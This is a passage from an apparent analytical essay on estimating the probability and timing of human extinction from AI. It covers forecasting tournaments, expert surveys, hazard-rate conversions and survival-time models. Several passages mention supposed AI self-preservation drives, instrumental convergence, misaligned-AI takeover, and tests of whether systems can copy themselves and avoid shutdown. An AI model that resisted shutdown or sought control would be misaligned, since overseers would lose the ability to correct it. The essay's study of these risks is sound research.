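3. Over all events, the advantage is a hundred times smaller, at around 0.0001 and 0.000001.
4. With N forecasts, luck shifts an average score by about √(0.1/N). For luck to be clearly smaller than F's advantage, N has to be about 10^8 for the logarithmic score and 10^12 for the Brier score.

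The enormous numbers depend on F and G predicting different events, so that chance affects their scores separately. If they predicted the same events, their scores would be identical on 99 out of every 100, and chance on those 99 would not affect the difference between their scores. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough to tell them apart under either rule. If every event had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough.

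A simpler check than the overall score is to count how many of the events that G rated at 1% actually happen. If each event really has a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none of the first 300 will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%. The essay's claim that systematic overestimation of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong.

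The same check is much harder to apply to someone who says "one in a million" than to someone who says "1%." To show that events rated one in a million happen less than once in 100,000 times, we would need about 300,000 such forecasts, with none of the events occurring.

A stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that even three hundred correct forecasts of rare weather or rare election results would be little evidence that someone can forecast extinction from AI. They imagine a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would start preparing, because skill with elections has no obvious connection to aliens. Extinction forecasts also have no date on which they could be settled and forecasters paid. Researchers have tried to avoid the wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers,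 a method that did well in tests on the effects of Covid-19 policies. But it rewards agreement, and where evidence is scarce, people may agree by copying a published number.

### Whether the numbers are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are inflated. Many people go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, which also gives them reason to think it could do so for the worse. They write that a high estimate has become a way for people in AI safety to show commitment. The forecasting community also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement already worried about extinction. A few elections would reveal a bias shared by election forecasters, but a bias in extinction forecasts can't be detected the same way because AI extinction can't happen repeatedly.

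titotal describes another source of inflation, an attempt at humility that goes wrong. Someone who knows little about supervolcanoes might think it arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone will not have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and answer 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the modest answer is 700 times too high. The wording of a question can have an even larger effect. In one survey that titotal cites, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when researchers asked for odds and gave examples of rare events.

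But biases can also lead people to underestimate the risk. titotal lists the expectation that the future will resemble the present, and the wish to avoid frightening information. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find the reasons less persuasive and leave them out of their essay, because they think the burden of proof is on people who call for restrictions on freedom. That rule may be reasonable for a legislature, but a survival-time model needs the best available estimate, and correcting only for upward biases would make that estimate too low.

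They also argue that under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster with only a wide range in mind will do best to report the higher end, because giving zero to an event that then happens brings an infinite penalty. Strictly, as they explain in a footnote, such a forecaster does best by reporting the mean of the range. If 1% and one in a million seem equally likely, the mean is about 0.5%, which is close to the top. But 0.5% is also the correct overall probability for someone with those beliefs, and the figure that the model requires, so the incentive inflates the estimate only if the range itself is wrong.

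### From a personal guess to public policy

The argument resurfaced in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could soon kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who works there on keeping AI systems in line with human values, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express, in *‘AI could kill all humans’*, stressed that this was his personal view and that Anthropic had not assigned any such probability. Yet within days, and with no new evidence, The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) presented his estimate as "Anthropic's admission" of the risk.

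International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, as telling the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but that 10% does not seem unreasonable. Both statements can be true if "not unreasonable" means only that no evidence rules 10% out. By that standard, 1% and 30% might also be "not unreasonable". A modeller could convert 10% in ten years into a constant hazard of 1.05% a year, but the extra digits would reflect no extra knowledge.

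Narayanan and Kapoor think guesses like these become dangerous when governments act on them. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricts the open release of AI models, for example, it owes an explanation to the companies and users who lose by it, and "a forecaster told us 10%" is not an explanation unless the forecaster can defend the number. In a world of about eight billion people, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000. The higher figure could seem to justify halting AI development, but nobody has a validated method for choosing between the two estimates.

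This argument applies to coercion, not to academic forecasting of AI risk or to private decisions based on the forecasts. A survival-time model restricts nobody, so the argument allows it to include a probability for AI, as long as a government does not treat that probability as a measurement.

Their own policy advice is open to a similar challenge. They recommend measures that would help even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk. Several readers at AI as Normal Technology asked how anyone can know that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it, and why policies shouldn't also have to work well if the risk is high. One can sometimes know that a policy changes a risk without knowing how large the risk is, just as one can know that seat belts save lives without knowing the chance of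 a crash. But such a claim still needs evidence, which the 2024 essay left for later.

Their later and longer essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argues that drastic action based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make matters worse, and recommends reducing uncertainty and building resilience instead. It describes what they see as the median outcome and does not try to quantify probabilities. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay repeats the contrast between AI risk estimates and the actuarial data behind insurance prices. A survival-time model can use little of this, because a reassuring median is compatible with either a 1% or a 40% chance of extinction. Narayanan's slides based on the same work, again titled *AI as Normal Technology*, answer the question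 of how prepared people are for catastrophic risks with "we're on track", which is a judgement about the size of a risk even though it gives no figure.

In 2026 they republished the original in AI as Normal Technology, with a new preface, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In the preface, they write that the latest estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They object only to forecasts of existential risk from AI, and they address their objection mainly to the policymakers who receive the numbers. They think that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and they do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan advises a panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the organisation behind the tournament.

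### Declining to give a number

Refusing to estimate can easily turn into assuming that the risk is small. Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. His example is an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. There is no base rate for such visits, but nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless. One could list a hundred things the aliens might want and put the risk at 1% because only one of them is killing everyone, but this would not help, since the answer would depend on how finely one had divided the harmless possibilities.

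Alexander's own rule for total ignorance, which is to assign 50%, has the same weakness. Someone who knew nothing about AI might give a 50% chance of extinction over the next century. Asked about each decade in turn, assuming humanity had survived so far, the same person might also answer 50% every time. Those answers imply a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving the century, rather than the 50% implied by the first answer. Alexander does not apply the rule to AI. He gives 33% after long thought, and he asks Cowen to argue for a number as well. Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33% to one reader and 1% to another.

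Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk of AI killing humanity completely unquantifiable, but also warns that it would be unwise to discount the fears. This is a defensible description of the evidence, but it doesn't tell anyone how much to spend on preventing the disaster. One reader of the 2024 essay observed that every way of setting priorities reflects some view of how likely the dangers are, even when people insist that they are uncertain.

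Leaving AI out of a survival-time model also reflects such a view. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish a clear account of their process and evidence with their numbers. A modeller who includes a guess for AI can do this by labelling it as a guess and showing how the survival curve changes with other values.

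## The case for using expert and forecaster judgement

A modeller who includes a guess for AI has to choose whose guess to use and how to collect it. Supporters of structured judgement think good choices can make the result worth using. They put one precisely worded question to many informed people, ask them to explain their answers, reward accuracy where they can, and combine the forecasts. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that even if the gains in information were modest and helped only with plans for the next one to five years, the expected value of the lives saved would be massive.

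Modellers can't avoid judgement, as the 2022 climate simulation showed. Asking a few dozen people who have studied a threat replaces one team's unexplained choice with written reasons that others can check, and it shows how far informed people disagree, though it doesn't produce data. If the question has a fixed date and a defined end event, the answers are also close to the form a survival-time model needs.

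### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest exercise of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate or long-run risks in general. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on short-range questions. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and their reasons. The organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

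For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, a method they call reciprocal scoring. The idea is that someone predicting the answers of careful people will look for good evidence, because the others are looking for it too.

Extinction in the tournament meant a world population below 5,000. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These were the median forecasts for AI:

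| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', but it comes from only 29 people. Forecasts also varied much more within each group than between the two medians. Apart from two far lower answers, the AI experts' forecasts ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Excluding zeros, the superforecasters' highest answer was about 100 billion times their lowest. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* found answers of exactly zero in all four risk categories it examined, mostly from superforecasters. Anyone who answers zero for AI is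 claiming that it cannot cause extinction this century, and nobody has evidence for that.

The experts may not be typical of people who know these subjects. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The briefing on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and this may have drawn answers towards that figure. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

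Both groups thought a catastrophe was several times more likely than extinction. In the team discussions, people with low forecasts for extinction often pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. People with high forecasts mentioned engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains.

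The superforecasters' 0.38% also reflects their doubt that sufficiently advanced AI will exist in time. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the economy as profoundly. Among the superforecasters who took this survey, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225% without the assumption and 1% with it. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the answers were 3% and 7%.

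The superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Someone who agrees with them about how dangerous AGI would be, but thinks it much more likely to arrive, should therefore start nearer to 1% than to 0.38%.

Despite their disagreement, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the threats. They mostly did the same with a $50 billion budget for a world not yet spending anything on these risks, though in the final survey the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. This supports the case for structured judgement, because forecasts too uncertain to give a survival curve can still be good enough to guide a decision.

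### From a cumulative probability to a hazard rate

The tournament asked for the probability of extinction by a date, while a survival-time model needs a hazard rate. If the hazard h is constant, the probability P of the event within T years is 1 − e^(−hT). Rearranging gives:

h = −ln(1 − P) / T

The AI experts' 3% converts to a hazard of 0.039% a year, which is −ln(0.97), or 0.0305, divided by the 78 years between 2022 and 2100. The mean survival time is then about 2,600 years. The superforecasters' 0.38% converts to a hazard of 0.0049% a year and a mean survival time of about 20,500 years.

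These mean survival times sound far more reassuring than the forecasts behind them. They depend on the hazard staying constant for thousands of years after 2100, a period the tournament's main questions did not cover. In the model with a mean of 2,600 years, 97% of the probability of extinction falls after 2100.

A constant hazard does not fit the forecasts before 2100 either. Because the organisers asked about three dates, we can work out a separate yearly hazard for each period:

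| Period | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2030 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 67,000 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 14,000 |

The constant hazard of 0.039% a year gives a chance of extinction by 2030 of about 0.31%, roughly 16 times the AI experts' median. For the superforecasters, the same method gives a figure nearly 400 times their own forecast for 2030.

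The superforecasters' hazard keeps rising after 2050, while the AI experts' hazard falls by more than a quarter. A fall would make sense if the danger were greatest around the arrival of advanced AI. But the median forecasts for 2050 and 2100 may come from different people, so the table may not match any one participant's views.

The conversion also treats each forecast as the risk from AI in a world without other threats. Participants were forecasting for the real world, where something else could cause extinction first, so the conversion understates the hazard. The error is tiny, because the superforecasters put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at only 1%.

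### Estimates that do not match the model

Toby Ord gave a higher figure in his book *The Precipice* (2020), a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI. Hadshar points out that Ord's estimate runs to 2120 and covers more than extinction. A 10% chance over 100 years corresponds to a constant hazard of 0.105% a year and a mean of about 950 years until an existential catastrophe. The mean time to extinction would be at least that long.

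In the best-known survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the 1,321 answers. They varied widely, with a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%.

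The question gave no date. If respondents had the next 20 years in mind, a 5% probability under a constant hazard implies a mean wait of about 390 years before the event. If they had the next thousand years in mind, the mean is about 19,500 years. A constant hazard also fits an undated question poorly, because over unlimited time it makes the event certain unless something else ends humanity first.

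The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, so a respondent who gave 5% might have attributed nearly all of that probability to extinction, or hardly any. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but a modeller would have to supply the date and the share of the probability that applies to extinction.

### Whether people persuade one another

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament's organisers hoped the two groups would reach agreement by combining the experts' knowledge of the subject with the superforecasters' skill at prediction. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

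They find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as probability theory requires. It makes more sense if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they could not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

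The 2022 discussions covered dozens of questions, so in April and May 2023 the organisers tried again with one main question, the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse of the population or economy that lasted at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of work by 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants spent a median of 31.

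The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this small change had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Converted to constant hazards, the final medians give mean times of about 345 years for the concerned group and 64,000 years for the sceptics.

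Rosenberg and colleagues could rule out some simple explanations for the disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so they understood one another. Both also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Doubts about timing therefore can't fully account for low estimates of extinction risk like the superforecasters' 0.38%.

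Instead, the groups disagreed about four things:

- how long AI would take to go far beyond humans in every relevant field;
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI;
- how well society would respond to the danger.

The sceptics also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. This is again the problem of choosing a reference class, and eight weeks of discussion did not solve it.

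Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what could happen by 2030 to bring the groups closer. One of the best candidates was a test, by the AI evaluation organisation METR or a similar group, of whether AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. A positive result would worry the sceptics, who gave more weight to demonstrations than to theory, and a negative one would reassure the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the result would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to only about 21.5 on average.

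The groups were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium. Survival curves for these outcomes would end fairly close together, at 0.6 and 0.7, but the concerned group's curve would drop centuries earlier.

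*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, and found a similar divide between two clusters of belief. Some saw future AI as a tool that its owners could switch off if it misbehaved. Others saw it as an agent that would develop its own drives for self-preservation and control. Safety researchers rated the statement that people can always turn off badly behaved AI 1.3 on average, compared with 2.9 among other academics, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

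Many of the experts knew little about the arguments for concern. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the argument that staying in operation helps an AI system with almost any goal. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that better communication should start with the basic concepts.

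The link could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The 2023 project suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main cause of scepticism, because its sceptics studied the arguments for weeks and still gave 0.12%. Field's sample is also weak evidence about the profession, because only about 10% of those invited replied and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

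Some of the disagreement may come from vague wording. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone could consistently hold both views if they thought the risk was 1% and often heard others put it at 20%, but researchers would have to ask for numerical estimates to find this out.

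### Whether accurate forecasters agree

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, which gave the organisers a way to check whether the more accurate participants leaned towards one side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. This table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

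| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on the same general advance in AI, so the evidence is much weaker, and perhaps not much stronger than the 4 to 1 from the Olympiad alone. It is still a good reason to distrust forecasts of low risk that depend on slow AI progress, though it is much less relevant to those that depend on extinction being difficult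 to cause.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts in their own fields were about equally accurate. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen, which helps explain why their lead on AI did not carry over. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

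The organisers found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and views about long-term risks, so picking the best short-range forecasters would not favour either a high or a low figure for AI risk. The individual forecasts were also less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. This success does not carry over to a model of AI extinction, because a no-change rule would put the risk at zero every year, even in the year extinction occurred.

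Participants with the highest reciprocal scores, which measure skill at predicting other people's answers, gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, the latter less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. These lower estimates deserve more weight if people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting events. Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters owed their better scores to predicting other superforecasters, and that they are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts with one another. The top fifth of AI experts also included only five people.

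Other forecasters with good records have given much higher numbers. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting group, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, provided that no earlier catastrophe prevented it. Takeover is a different event from extinction, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Nobody can directly verify skill at forecasting rare events, so a modeller can't choose between the groups by testing them.

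### What averaging can do

Combining forecasts improved accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions, where the median forecast was better than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Averaging works when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel. It can't remove a mistake everyone shares, and both groups were too cautious about all four AI results in the table.

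The estimate also depends on which average the modeller uses. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If a modeller thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct overall probability. The median gives less influence to careless or extreme answers. A geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together before taking a root, is zero if any respondent answers zero. For a risk over 100 years, using the mean instead of the median would shorten the expected survival time from about 1,950 years to about 570.

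Shared mistakes matter more as the number of respondents grows. Suppose that the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ. The average of n answers is then only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The AI researchers' answers had a standard deviation five times as large. The models' close agreement is less impressive if their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the 241 models would be equivalent to about ten independent respondents, and with a correlation of 0.5, about two.

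The true correlation is probably high. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which may include this exact question and the researchers' published answers. They also use similar methods to shape how models respond. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and such sources may also have influenced the rest. Kauk thinks the 10% plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, modified by the developers' training.

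Two results are harder to explain as copying. The typical estimate rose from 7% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' best estimates but raised the upper end of their ranges. If price is a rough guide to ability, the more capable models may have information about AI that the others lack, or they may just have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk.

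Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, which fits either explanation. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers stay the same when developers keep published estimates out of the training data. Without such a test, a modeller who averages the researchers' 5% with the language models' 10% may be counting the researchers' views twice.

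## The case for modelling: AI as a continuing danger or a one-time transition

A forecast such as 5% by 2100 does not show when the danger would be greatest or whether it would ever end, and a survival curve depends on both. Several researchers have nevertheless included AI in mathematical models of survival. They had no more past cases to count than Jiang and colleagues did, so they chose how the risk would change over time, assumed some of the inputs and calculated the consequences. The first choice matters because two models can give the same risk by 2100 but very different risks for the centuries after it.

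### A superintelligence as one more dangerous actor

A continuing risk is the simplest form, with the same hazard every year for as long as the danger exists. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018), John Sotos, a physician and military officer, imagines a world in which E people or organisations each have the means to end civilisation. They act independently, and each has the same probability P of doing it in any year. The probability that civilisation lasts y years is then:

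S(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

When P is small, the median survival time is about 0.7 divided by E × P. Sotos was mainly concerned with engineered diseases but noted that machine intelligences could also count as actors. His end event, like that of the 2022 simulation, is the loss of interstellar communication.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) calculates how much a superintelligence would shorten civilisation's median survival time. Sotos defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, and he counts either collapse or extinction as the end of civilisation. He starts with 3,000 molecular biologists who each have a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation in a given year. Their combined hazard is 0.3% a year, which gives a median survival time of 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same one-in-a-million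 risk shortens the median by only 28 days.

The result depends on giving the AI a single biologist's risk. Here is what his formula gives with the same 3,000 biologists and other values for the AI:

| AI's own risk per year | Median survival time | Loss from adding the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 231 years | 28 days |
| 0.01% | 224 years | 7 years |
| 0.056% | 195 years | 36 years |
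| 1% | 53 years | 178 years |
| 5% | 13 years | 218 years |

The 0.056% comes from a 2008 survey that Sotos cites, in which researchers gave a 5% chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100. Spread evenly over 92 years, 5% is about 0.056% a year. Sotos considers risks of 0.01% and 5% a year. He compares the 5% case to giving 50,000 people the ability to end civilisation, and argues that this is more likely, and will happen sooner, than software that wants to kill everyone. He may be right, but his argument is about how probable such an AI is. If one existed, it would matter greatly. Sotos's example of billionaires shows how much one actor can matter. If 2,755 billionaires each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a civilisation-ending plague, civilisation's median survival time would be 251 years, but if just one had a 15% yearly chance, it would be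 4.2 years.

Sotos is more convincing when he argues that a superintelligence can do harm only through things it can reach, such as laboratories, weapons and people. Humans with much more limited software can already misuse many of these. In his model, software that increased the number of dangerous biologists from 3,000 to 30,000 would cut the median from 231 years to 23. He also argues that an AI can't add much risk to a world that is already nearly doomed. If people had a 99% chance of ending civilisation in the next 20 years, the AI could add at most one percentage point. But his 3,000 biologists have less than a 6% chance of doing so in 20 years, so an AI could still add a lot of risk.

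The inputs are assumptions. Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years, but that count does not show how many of them could make a civilisation-ending disease. He thinks one in a million is probably too low for P. If P were one in a million for each of the 180,000, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. Civilisation would still have had about a 41% chance of surviving from 2021 to 2026, so its survival is only weak evidence against even these figures.

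The calculation also treats the superintelligence as already present today. If an AI with a 1% yearly risk instead arrives in 40 years, the date Jiang and colleagues derived from supercomputer speeds, the biologists are the only danger until then. The median survival time is then about 84 years rather than 53.

### A danger that comes once

A constant hazard suits the risk of misuse, because people could misuse a technology in any year. It suits loss of control less well, because that danger may be greatest when people first build AI that surpasses human ability. Humanity might die out soon afterwards if they lose control, but the danger might be largely over if they keep control or the system turns out to share human goals.

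This is a one-time transition risk, and a modeller can describe it with two inputs. The arrival rate, a, is the probability per year that such AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. The conditional risk, q, is the probability that its arrival leads to extinction. If extinction follows quickly when it happens at all, and q is the same whenever AI arrives, then:

Probability of extinction from AI by time t = q(1 − e^(−at))

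The part in brackets is the probability that AI has arrived by time t. Multiplying it by q gives the probability that AI has arrived and caused extinction, and the survival function is 1 minus the result.

This example assumes that AI surpassing human ability has an arrival rate of 2% a year and a 10% risk of causing extinction if it arrives. Both figures are illustrative. The probability that it arrives in the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is 1 − e^(−1.48), or 77%. The probability of extinction is a tenth of that, or 7.7%. This risk rises towards 10% as arrival becomes more certain, but never exceeds 10%.

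A modeller who knew only the 7.7% might convert it to a constant hazard, as in the conversions from the forecasting tournament. That hazard is about 0.109% a year. The two models agree in 2100 and then separate:

| Years from now | AI has arrived | Extinction, one-time risk | Extinction, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 63% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 74 | 77% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
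| 200 | 98% | 9.8% | 20% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 10% | 66% |

Humanity has a 34% chance of surviving AI for 1,000 years under the constant hazard and a 90% chance under the one-time risk. In the one-time model, the hazard starts at a times q, or 0.2% a year. It falls to about 0.05% by 2100 and 0.004% after 200 years, because if humanity is still alive by then, it has probably already been through the transition.

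A forecast for one date isn't enough to estimate both the arrival rate a and the conditional risk q. A 7.7% risk by 2100 would also fit an arrival rate of 10% a year with a conditional risk of 7.7%, or an arrival rate of 0.5% a year with a conditional risk of 25%. The long-run risk is more than three times as high in the second case. Asking forecasters about an earlier date too would help, since the risk in the first ten years would be 4.9% with the faster arrival rate and 1.2% with the slower one. Researchers can also ask about the conditional risk directly, as the tournament's follow-up survey did.

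### Why "average years" cannot express a one-time risk

Medical statisticians use a curve of this shape, called a cure model, when a treatment permanently cures some patients. The mean survival time equals the area under the survival curve. In the example, the curve never falls below 0.9, so every further century adds at least 90 years to the area. The mean survival time is therefore infinite if AI is the only risk.

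This would be true of any one-time risk below 100%. Even if AI had a 99% chance of causing extinction, it would never do so in the remaining 1% of futures, so the average would still be infinite. The example has no finite median either, because the curve never reaches 50%.

If Jiang and colleagues had simulated this risk 100,000 times, as they did for nuclear war, about 10,000 runs would have ended in extinction, after 50 years on average, and the other 90,000 would have continued until the program's time limit. The average across all runs would be about 18,000 years with the 20,000-year limit of their nuclear program and about 900,000 years with a million-year limit, so the result would depend on the limit the programmer chose. Averaging only the runs that ended in extinction would give 50 years whether q was 1% or 99%, which is the same fault as in the 2022 paper's 40-year figure.

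Adding other threats makes the mean survival time finite, but its value then depends mostly on those threats. Suppose the other threats together have a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, so that the mean would be 1,000 years without AI. Adding the one-time risk lowers it to about 905 years. If surviving the transition also halved the other hazards, because AI helped people prevent pandemics and wars, the mean would rise to about 1,760 years. Yet the chance of surviving the next century would be 85%, compared with 90% without AI. The increase in the mean comes entirely from the time after the transition, so people living through the transition would gain little from it. Modellers can avoid this problem by reporting the chance of survival to fixed dates.

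The 90% plateau also depends on the danger ending. People would probably go on building more capable systems, and if each new generation carried its own independent 10% risk, the chance of surviving seven of them would be under 50%. Someone could also misuse a controllable AI in any year. Even a tiny continuing hazard after the transition would eventually bring the survival curve down to zero. The mean survival time in the example would be about 9,000 years if that hazard were 0.01% a year and about 90,000 years if it were 0.001%, although the risk by 2100 would be almost the same in both cases.

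### A temporary period of high risk

Many writers on existential risk think humanity is living through a "time of perils", a period of unusually high risk that will end if people survive it. Pablo, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum about how long this period might last, quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries. Shulman's reasons include cheap detection of dangerous microbes, supply chains that are easy to rebuild, settlements in space, and well-behaved AI that stops dangerous AI. These are predictions, and the last assumes that AI development goes well.

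Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out the mathematical conditions for such a period. They define catastrophe as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. They begin with a hazard that depends only on the level of technology and add it up over all future time. If the total is X, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). Lasting survival is possible only if X is finite, so the hazard must fall towards zero fast enough. For example, a hazard that starts at 0.1% a year and halves every 50 years adds up to 0.072, which gives a 93% chance of lasting survival. If the hazard stays at 0.1% a year, the total grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain.

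They conclude from this that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely, which many people worried about AI would dispute. If humanity went through the same stages in half the time, it would spend half as long at each dangerous level. In the example, the total hazard would fall to 0.036 and the chance of survival would rise to 96%. If progress stopped for good at a dangerous level, the hazard would continue forever and catastrophe would be certain. They ask readers to imagine returning the world to 1924 over and over. The yearly risk might have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again each time.

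This holds only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology becomes more dangerous over time while independent safety measures steadily improve. Lasting survival is possible under the original pace of change, but speeding up the dangerous technology alone can reduce the probability of survival to zero. The example is about technology in general, but it would apply to AI if companies made AI more capable faster than anyone learned to control it.

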